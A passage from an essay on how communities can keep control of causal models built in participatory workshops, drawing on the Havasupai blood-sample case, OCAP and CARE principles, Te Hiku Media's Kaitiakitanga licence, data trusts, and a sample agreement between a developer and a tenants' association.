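Companies can reasonably reply that workshops will never reach enough people. Four calls with a handful of participants produced one health model, while Google's products reach people all over the world. Most development teams will never hold a workshop, so without a stored community model they may have to rely on their own guesses. Martin wrote of building "global-scale" knowledge of society for this reason.

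Reuse could also spare communities work. People with several chronic illnesses should not have to explain to every hospital software company why they miss appointments. An open library of models would let groups learn from one another, including those that could not afford a modeller. If every reuse required a new workshop, much of what people had already explained would be wasted.

Reusing models widely also spreads their mistakes. A developer who found the health model in a repository might copy its two-to-one ratio for forgetting deaths and good experiences into a dozen other models, without knowing that the organisers had chosen it using their own judgement. The model also reflects American insurance and the memory of Tuskegee, so it would be a poor guide to why patients in Lagos or Glasgow avoid a clinic.

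*Participation in the age of foundation models*, by Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, examined this tension between scale and participation. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks. The researchers argued that communities cannot meaningfully shape a system meant for every purpose, because they cannot foresee or discuss all its possible harms. They proposed adding a shared layer for each field, such as clinical care or financial services, where the people affected could set rules and build resources for many products. They illustrated this with three case studies but did not test whether companies would accept it.

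Applying this to community models would allow a good deal of reuse. Patients' groups could maintain a model of why people avoid screening, say which countries and illnesses it covers, and correct it as they learned more. Twenty hospital software companies could use it without each holding a workshop. A company that wanted to use the same model for advertising or for training a general chatbot would need the groups' permission.

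## How a community could keep control of its model

A patients' group that wants a company to ask before reusing the group's model needs some way to oblige the company to do so. Privacy law and research ethics rules seldom create that obligation, because they mainly protect individuals. Communities that wanted control over knowledge about themselves as a group have had to rely on a combination of contracts, licences, trusts and physical possession of the files. Indigenous peoples have the most experience of this, though with blood samples and speech recordings rather than causal models.

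### What existing rules leave out

Data protection laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people rights over data that relate to them and could identify them. A recording of a modelling session usually qualifies because it contains participants' voices, so a resident could ask for it and often demand its deletion. Residents would usually have no such rights over the causal loop diagram they draw, because an arrow from late fees to missed payments describes nobody in particular.

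Canadian legislation similarly protects individual privacy but not the privacy of First Nations communities, according to *First Nations Data Governance, Privacy, and the Importance of the OCAP® principles*. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, reports that New Zealand's Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy rights either, although large companies can now draw inferences about whole groups.

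An ethics board examines a research project before it starts, but the US rules for federally funded research on people give the board little reason to ask what a debt collector could do with the finished diagram from a CBSD project. The board has to weigh a project's risks against its benefits. Under 45 CFR 46.111, however, it should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. This limit stops a board from blocking a study because its members dislike the policies it might support.

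Even this review may not be required once researchers remove names from their data, because US regulators treat research on such data as outside the rules on human subjects. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* points out that the data can still stigmatise a group if the group's name is left in. As a partial remedy, SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, asks boards in *The protection of non-subjects from research harm* to identify and reduce risks to living people who are not research subjects, which would include a borrower who never came to the workshop. Boards need not follow this advice, and the federal rule usually does not cover a company that pays for its own workshops.

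### Blood given for diabetes research

The Havasupai, a small tribe who live in a village at the bottom of the Grand Canyon in Arizona, found out what these gaps can lead to. In 1989 one of them asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University who had worked with the tribe since 1963, to look into an apparent epidemic of diabetes. He brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin told her that the Havasupai would probably not be interested, but almost immediately she applied for a grant to study it among them, and she received it. This account comes from the Arizona Court of Appeals' decision in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), where the court viewed the facts in the light most favourable to the Havasupai because there had been no trial.

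Between 1990 and 1992, researchers took blood from more than 200 Havasupai people. In exchange, the university let 15 members of the tribe attend some summer courses free. The researchers soon concluded that genes did not explain the diabetes in the tribe, and for the Havasupai, the project should have ended there. But researchers at Arizona State and elsewhere kept using the samples, producing at least four doctoral dissertations and various papers, some on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia to North America. The migration work contradicted the Havasupai belief that they originated in the Grand Canyon.

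The consent form was much broader than what the people who signed it thought they had agreed to. It allowed researchers to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", according to Sterling (2011) in *Genetic Research among the Havasupai*. Most of the signers had not finished high school, many spoke English as a second language, and all believed they were giving blood for diabetes research. *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* explains that the tribal council had authorised only diabetes research. The form's wording arguably covered research on schizophrenia, but not on the history of human migration.

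In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, attended a student's dissertation defence and asked how he had obtained the donors' permission. The answer was equivocal at best. A few days later the anthropologist, who had learned in 2002 that the research was continuing, told the tribal council that the university might have mishandled the samples. In May the tribe banished the university's professors and employees from its reservation.

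The tribe and 52 of its members sued separately in 2004. A trial court dismissed both cases because the notices sent to the state before the suits did not give enough facts to support the sums demanded. The court of appeals reinstated the cases in 2008. Neither ruling decided whether the researchers had acted wrongly. In April 2010 the university settled, agreeing to return the samples and pay $700,000 to 41 members, or about $17,000 each. Sterling adds that the terms included scholarships and help in seeking federal money for a clinic, and that the university had reportedly spent more than $1.7 million defending itself.

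The case ended in a settlement, so it set no legal standard. Mello and Wolf (2010) note in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* that it left open what researchers must obtain before they use stored samples for something new. But it shows fairly clearly that a broad statement of purpose protects participants poorly, because the people who wrote it will also interpret it. If borrowers agree that a lender may use their model "to improve customer outcomes", the lender can interpret that to cover almost anything. A consent form for a causal model would protect them better if it named the permitted uses and required the lender to ask again about any other.

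Participants also need a way to learn about new uses. The Havasupai samples passed between researchers for about ten years before anyone told the tribe. If the university had been required to log who received samples and why, and to show the log to the tribal council each year, the council could have objected much sooner.

The harm was partly collective, and existing rules handled that badly. A federal court dismissed the claims the tribe had brought on its members' behalf, although the tribe could still pursue some claims of its own. In *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents*, Drabiak-Syed (2016) argues that ethics boards should count harms to a group, its culture and its dignity as research risks. Some of the harm may also have been medical, since the members' lawyers wrote that many of their clients had become afraid to go to the health clinic or give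 blood for a diagnosis.

The university could at least return the blood, but returning a causal diagram would not stop anyone who had read it from redrawing it.

### Principles and community ethics boards

First Nations in Canada use four principles called OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession). Under these principles, a First Nation collectively owns information about its people, controls how researchers collect and use it, and decides who else has access. Possession means physical control of the data. *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* (2022), published by FNIGC, the First Nations organisation responsible for the principles, describes possession as how a people can assert and protect ownership.

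In CBSD, possession would cover the simulation file, the equations, the facilitators' notes and any recordings. Regardless of how residents are described in their contract, they do not possess their model if they leave a workshop with a printed diagram and the company keeps everything else.

The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) address purpose more directly than OCAP does. They came out of a 2018 workshop in Botswana, according to *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence* (Sapignoli and Hudson, 2026). Hudson helped write the principles. A community following OCAP might reasonably be satisfied with a model that it owned and stored securely, while one following CARE would also ask whether the people represented in the model were any better off.

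Communities can turn either set of principles into rules, though neither is law. Some First Nations have passed their own privacy laws, set up research review committees and negotiated data-sharing agreements, as the University of Toronto's *The First Nations Principles of Ownership, Control, Access, and Possession (OCAP®)* describes. A review committee could read a CBSD proposal before the first session and the finished model before publication. It could ask how a landlord, a lender or the police might use each arrow in the diagram. Under the US rule, a university's board could not consider most of those questions.

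A committee needs clear instructions to do this well. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities*, a systematic review, assessed 38 guidelines and found some vague about reusing data. Some suggested only getting broad consent for "future research", which is close to the kind of consent that failed to protect the Havasupai.

Authority matters even more than instructions. The Havasupai could banish a university because they govern a reservation, whereas a neighbourhood group cannot stop a developer from hiring a hotel room and inviting residents. Michael Running Wolf, an AI ethicist quoted in Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*, says that even an American tribe's sovereignty covers only work done within its borders, so someone who gathers data elsewhere can avoid it.

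### A licence for Māori speech tools

A licence can apply to people outside a community's territory if they want something the community holds. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, ran the 2018 campaign in which Māori speakers recorded their language. About 2,500 people contributed more than 200,000 phrases, according to Sapignoli and Hudson. Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition tools and wrote the Kaitiakitanga licence (a *kaitiaki* is roughly a guardian) to govern them.

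Developers who want to connect their software to Te Hiku's speech tools must first sign a legally binding agreement. According to Kukutai, the agreement forbids uses including surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, and building collections of Māori text or speech. The licence for Kaituhi, a transcription service from Te Hiku Media, also forbids using it to build Māori datasets or language models. Without that term, a company could run thousands of broadcasts through the service and train a competing tool on the transcripts.

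Te Hiku had considered giving away its tools and data. *The Kaitiakitanga License* for its pronunciation app recognises the importance of public tools and data, but says that most Māori may lack the resources to benefit from them. For example, a technology company with its own data centres could do far more with an open archive than a village school could.

The licence did not stop others from building Māori speech technology. In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Context reports that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) criticised the release on behalf of Te Hiku's language project, Papa Reo. They asked where the data had come from, who had given access to it, and who had given anyone the right to make something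 from it and then open-source the result (quoted in Willison, 2023). OpenAI had presented the open release as a foundation for useful applications and further research. It did not respond to Context's request for comment.

A licence binds only those who accept it. OpenAI could gather Māori speech from the web without accepting one, and several chatbots now write the language fluently. Refusing to sell its recordings therefore did not let Te Hiku control whether machines would speak Māori, but it left Te Hiku with its own tools and the power to choose who used them.

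A community could attach a similar licence to a causal model, allowing tenants' groups and clinics to use it but forbidding anyone to use it to set fees, target advertisements or train a chatbot. The licence would protect a causal model less well than it protects speech recordings, because a developer needs many hours of recordings to build a speech tool but can remember the most useful causal link in a diagram after seeing it once. The developer would therefore have to sign before the first session, since they may have learned the valuable part by the end of it.

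A newer case shows how such control can work when a company helps fund the model. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), an IEEE Spectrum article, describes a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect, built by Te Taka Keegan and Kingsley Eng at the University of Waikato. They recorded under eight hours of speech from one woman, Ngaringi Katipa. When 68 fluent speakers tried to tell her recordings from the synthetic voice, they were right only 65% of the time. Google helped fund the work but, according to Keegan, attached no conditions and claimed no ownership. The grant allowed the team to pay Katipa fairly.

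Keegan has not released the voice publicly. Under ordinary intellectual property law it belongs to Katipa, but Keegan says that in Māori terms it belongs to the collective, and he wants the three tribes she is affiliated with to be its guardians. In May 2026 he was still discussing this with them. The project is therefore good evidence that a funder can pay without taking control, but it doesn't yet show how the three tribes would settle a disagreement. It also runs on a year of computing power donated by a New Zealand company, after which somebody will have to pay for it.

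Some Māori technologists doubt that "ownership" is the right word. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports on a workshop where Amber Craig described information as a living treasure that people look after rather than own. A contract could reflect this by naming a guardian with duties to the group, including people not yet born, instead of an owner who is free to sell.

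### Trusts and the location of the files

Residents could transfer their model to a trust before a company sees it. A trust is a long-established legal arrangement in which trustees hold property and must manage it for its beneficiaries. In a data trust, the property is data or the rights to control them. The company would apply to the trustees for each use of the model. The trust would still exist after the workshop's participants moved away, and a trustee who sold the model to a debt collector could be personally liable. But the trust would cost money to run, and residents would need a way to remove trustees who stopped listening to them.

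Alternatively, the contributors could form a cooperative and vote on its decisions as members. Running Wolf has suggested one that could pay Indigenous communities for their data.

Te Kāhui Raraunga, a charitable trust that works on data for a national forum of Māori tribal leaders, is one such body. It runs a platform that gives tribes access to data about their own people, mostly from government agencies. Kukutai reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic, tribes used it to find neighbourhood blocks with low vaccination rates and direct their outreach there. The US army used similarly detailed census tables against people of Japanese ancestry, whereas the tribes used data about their own people for their own purposes.

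In June 2026 the same trust was preparing to offer Māori organisations their own decentralised storage network, independent of government sites, according to *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026). The Office of the Māori Trustee reached a deal with Microsoft to move its data from overseas to a data centre in New Zealand. The deal took years to negotiate, according to *Fears that New Zealanders are losing control of their private information*, the description of a podcast episode about it. Data in an American company's cloud is subject to American law, and the episode considers whether New Zealand can achieve full data sovereignty at all.

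A neighbourhood group could not spend years negotiating with Microsoft, but it may not need to, because a system dynamics model is a small file that residents can keep on a laptop with a backup at the library. Thousands of hours of audio need far more storage, so possession is one of the few parts of control that is easier to achieve with a causal model than with speech recordings.

Keeping possession of its causal model could also help a community prevent language models from being trained on it, which matters because developers cannot easily remove what a language model has learned. Keegan thinks an entirely Māori generative AI model would cost too much to build. According to Sapignoli and Hudson, he suggests adapting existing models by giving them controlled access to Māori knowledge held in repositories that Māori govern. A company's chatbot could similarly query a community's causal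 model on the community's own server without being trained on it. If the company broke the terms, the community could cut off access, although the company might have kept the answers it had already received.

### Refusal and the case for open models

All these tools assume that the community wants to share something. Eve Tuck, the critic of damage-centred research, and K. Wayne Yang questioned that assumption in *R-Words: Refusing Research* (2014). They argued that universities do not deserve some kinds of knowledge, and that research may not be the help a community needs. They drew on the anthropologist Audra Simpson, who studied her own Mohawk community and deliberately left out what people chose not to tell outsiders.

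Tuck and Yang think refusal can also change the subject of the research. Suppose a lender wants borrowers to explain how they survive a month without wages. The borrowers could decline and offer to model how the lender sets its fees and decides when to call in debt collectors. That model might explain missed payments just as well, and it would expose the lender's habits instead of those of the families.

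A community that refuses research can later reconsider. The Navajo Nation placed a moratorium on genetic research in 2002, partly because of past exploitation and partly because it had no policy for such research. Its leaders have since explored lifting it. *Perspectives on Genetic Research* reports a survey of 690 Navajo people, in which those who knew about the moratorium were more willing to donate samples under certain conditions, such as community involvement and approval by community leaders. This does not show that the moratorium made them more willing, but it suggests that people can support a refusal and still want the research on better terms. The survey also found that 63% had never heard of the moratorium, so leaders can refuse research on behalf of people who do not know about the decision.

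There is also a strong case for making a model open, because outsiders can then check it. Readers can spot the lending simulation's very long loans only because Martin and colleagues printed the formula, whereas anyone who wants to test the health diagnosis model's assumptions about memory has to ask its authors for the full documentation. A company could also hide a mistake by keeping its model closed and saying that it was respecting the community.

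When a model stays private, other communities also lose the chance to adapt it, which might have saved a tenants' association in another city months of work. Open publication is the simplest way to reach groups that nobody has thought to contact. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) quotes a researcher who said that withholding models because of their dangers was "not a research mindset". Mahelona replies that privileged groups may gain more from public goods than the people who supplied those goods, and compares companies collecting Indigenous speech with museums collecting Indigenous artefacts.

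The case for openness is strongest when somebody uses a model to make decisions about people, because those people need to know whether the model is right. The case is much weaker for details that do not affect the decision. A city that uses a model to set the size of rent grants should publish the equations that calculate the amount, but it does not need to publish which churches lend money to which families.

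Staged publication can give a community some privacy while still opening its model to outside scrutiny. The group first keeps the model to itself. It then shows the complete version to an independent reviewer, chosen by both sides, who promises confidentiality. Next it publishes a version without the sensitive links and states that it has removed some. Later it can vote on releasing the rest. Removing only the numbers would not be enough, because the sensitive part of a causal model is often the link itself. Readers of the reduced version may be unable to reproduce the results, so they have to rely on the reviewer. A group that is unsure should probably start by publishing less, since it can release more later but cannot take anything back.

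### An agreement before the first session

Suppose a city hires a software developer to predict which households will need emergency help with rent. The developer asks a neighbourhood tenants' association to build a causal model of how people fall behind on rent. Before the first session, the developer and the association might sign an agreement like this.

| Term | What they agree | What a court could enforce | What rests on trust |
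|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The developer may use the model only to direct rent grants, and never for evictions, rent setting or screening tenants | An order to stop a forbidden use | The developer reporting its uses honestly |
| Detail withheld | The association keeps the recordings and can leave any variable or arrow out of the developer's copy | Confidentiality of files and notes | Staff not acting on what they heard |
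| Ownership | The association owns the diagram, simulation and notes, and licenses them for two years | Copyright in the files and the limits of the licence | The developer not rebuilding the same ideas in its own words |
| Later use | Any sale, new product or AI training needs written permission, and anyone who receives a copy must sign the same terms | Damages from the developer, and the terms against anyone who signed | Copies not reaching people who never signed |
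| Veto | The association has 30 days to block a release if the developer has changed the prediction target or removed a link | An order to halt the release | The developer describing its changes fully |
| Exit | Either side can leave with 30 days' notice, after which the developer deletes its copies and hands over a working file | The handover, and a signed statement that it has deleted everything | The statement being true |

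Courts differ between countries, but they can generally enforce terms that are specific and backed by evidence. A promise to show the association a log of every use on the first of each month is specific and easy to prove, unlike a promise to "treat residents as partners". The log also lets a court examine some of what is in the last column, because a false entry would itself be a breach.

The association has to exist in law before it can sign, so an informal group of neighbours would need to register or ask an established charity to sign for it. Copyright normally belongs to whoever writes the simulation, or to their employer, so the developer would own the file unless it transferred the rights in writing. Joint ownership can leave the association without control over who uses the model. In the United States, one co-owner can usually license a work to others without asking the rest, as long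 as it shares the profits. Copyright also covers only the drawing and the code, not the ideas in them, so only the promise of confidentiality would restrain a developer from using those ideas to write a new model.

Suing is expensive, as the university's legal bill in the Havasupai case suggests, and the harm from a lost secret can be hard to value in money. The agreement could set a fixed payment for each breach, but the amount must be a reasonable estimate of the harm, because courts often refuse to enforce penalties. The city could help more by putting the same terms into its own contract with the developer. *The urban right to AI* proposes that cities buying AI for public spaces include clauses on access for auditors, non-extractive participation, and dates on which a system must be approved again or retired. A city has lawyers and can withhold payment. But the association would then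 depend on the city, which might later want to use the predictions for something else.

Residents' pay should not depend on whether they approve the product. An hourly fee for every session, including the one in which they vote, would let them veto the product without losing pay. Co-authorship can also give them a say over publications, because journals generally require every author to approve the final text. However, it would let landlords see their names, so the agreement could let people choose between their own name, the association's name and no credit.

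A community that holds a veto needs time to review requests. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) explains that its team is too small to answer every request and gives priority to Indigenous communities and those supporting them. A tenants' association run by volunteers would have even less time. The agreement should treat silence as a refusal. Otherwise, a developer could send a long technical document in August, get no reply, and release its product 30 days later. The association could also promise to put any major new use to a vote of all tenants, so that its committee does not decide for people who have never heard of the model.

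The exit term is the easiest to neglect, because the two sides get along when they sign. If the association leaves after the third session and the developer deletes its copies as promised, the residents may be left with a file that none of them can run. The Social System Design Lab, which practises CBSD, describes the method as an investment in skills that last after a project ends. The developer could agree to train at least two residents on free software from the first session, and to let them run the simulation themselves before each meeting ends.
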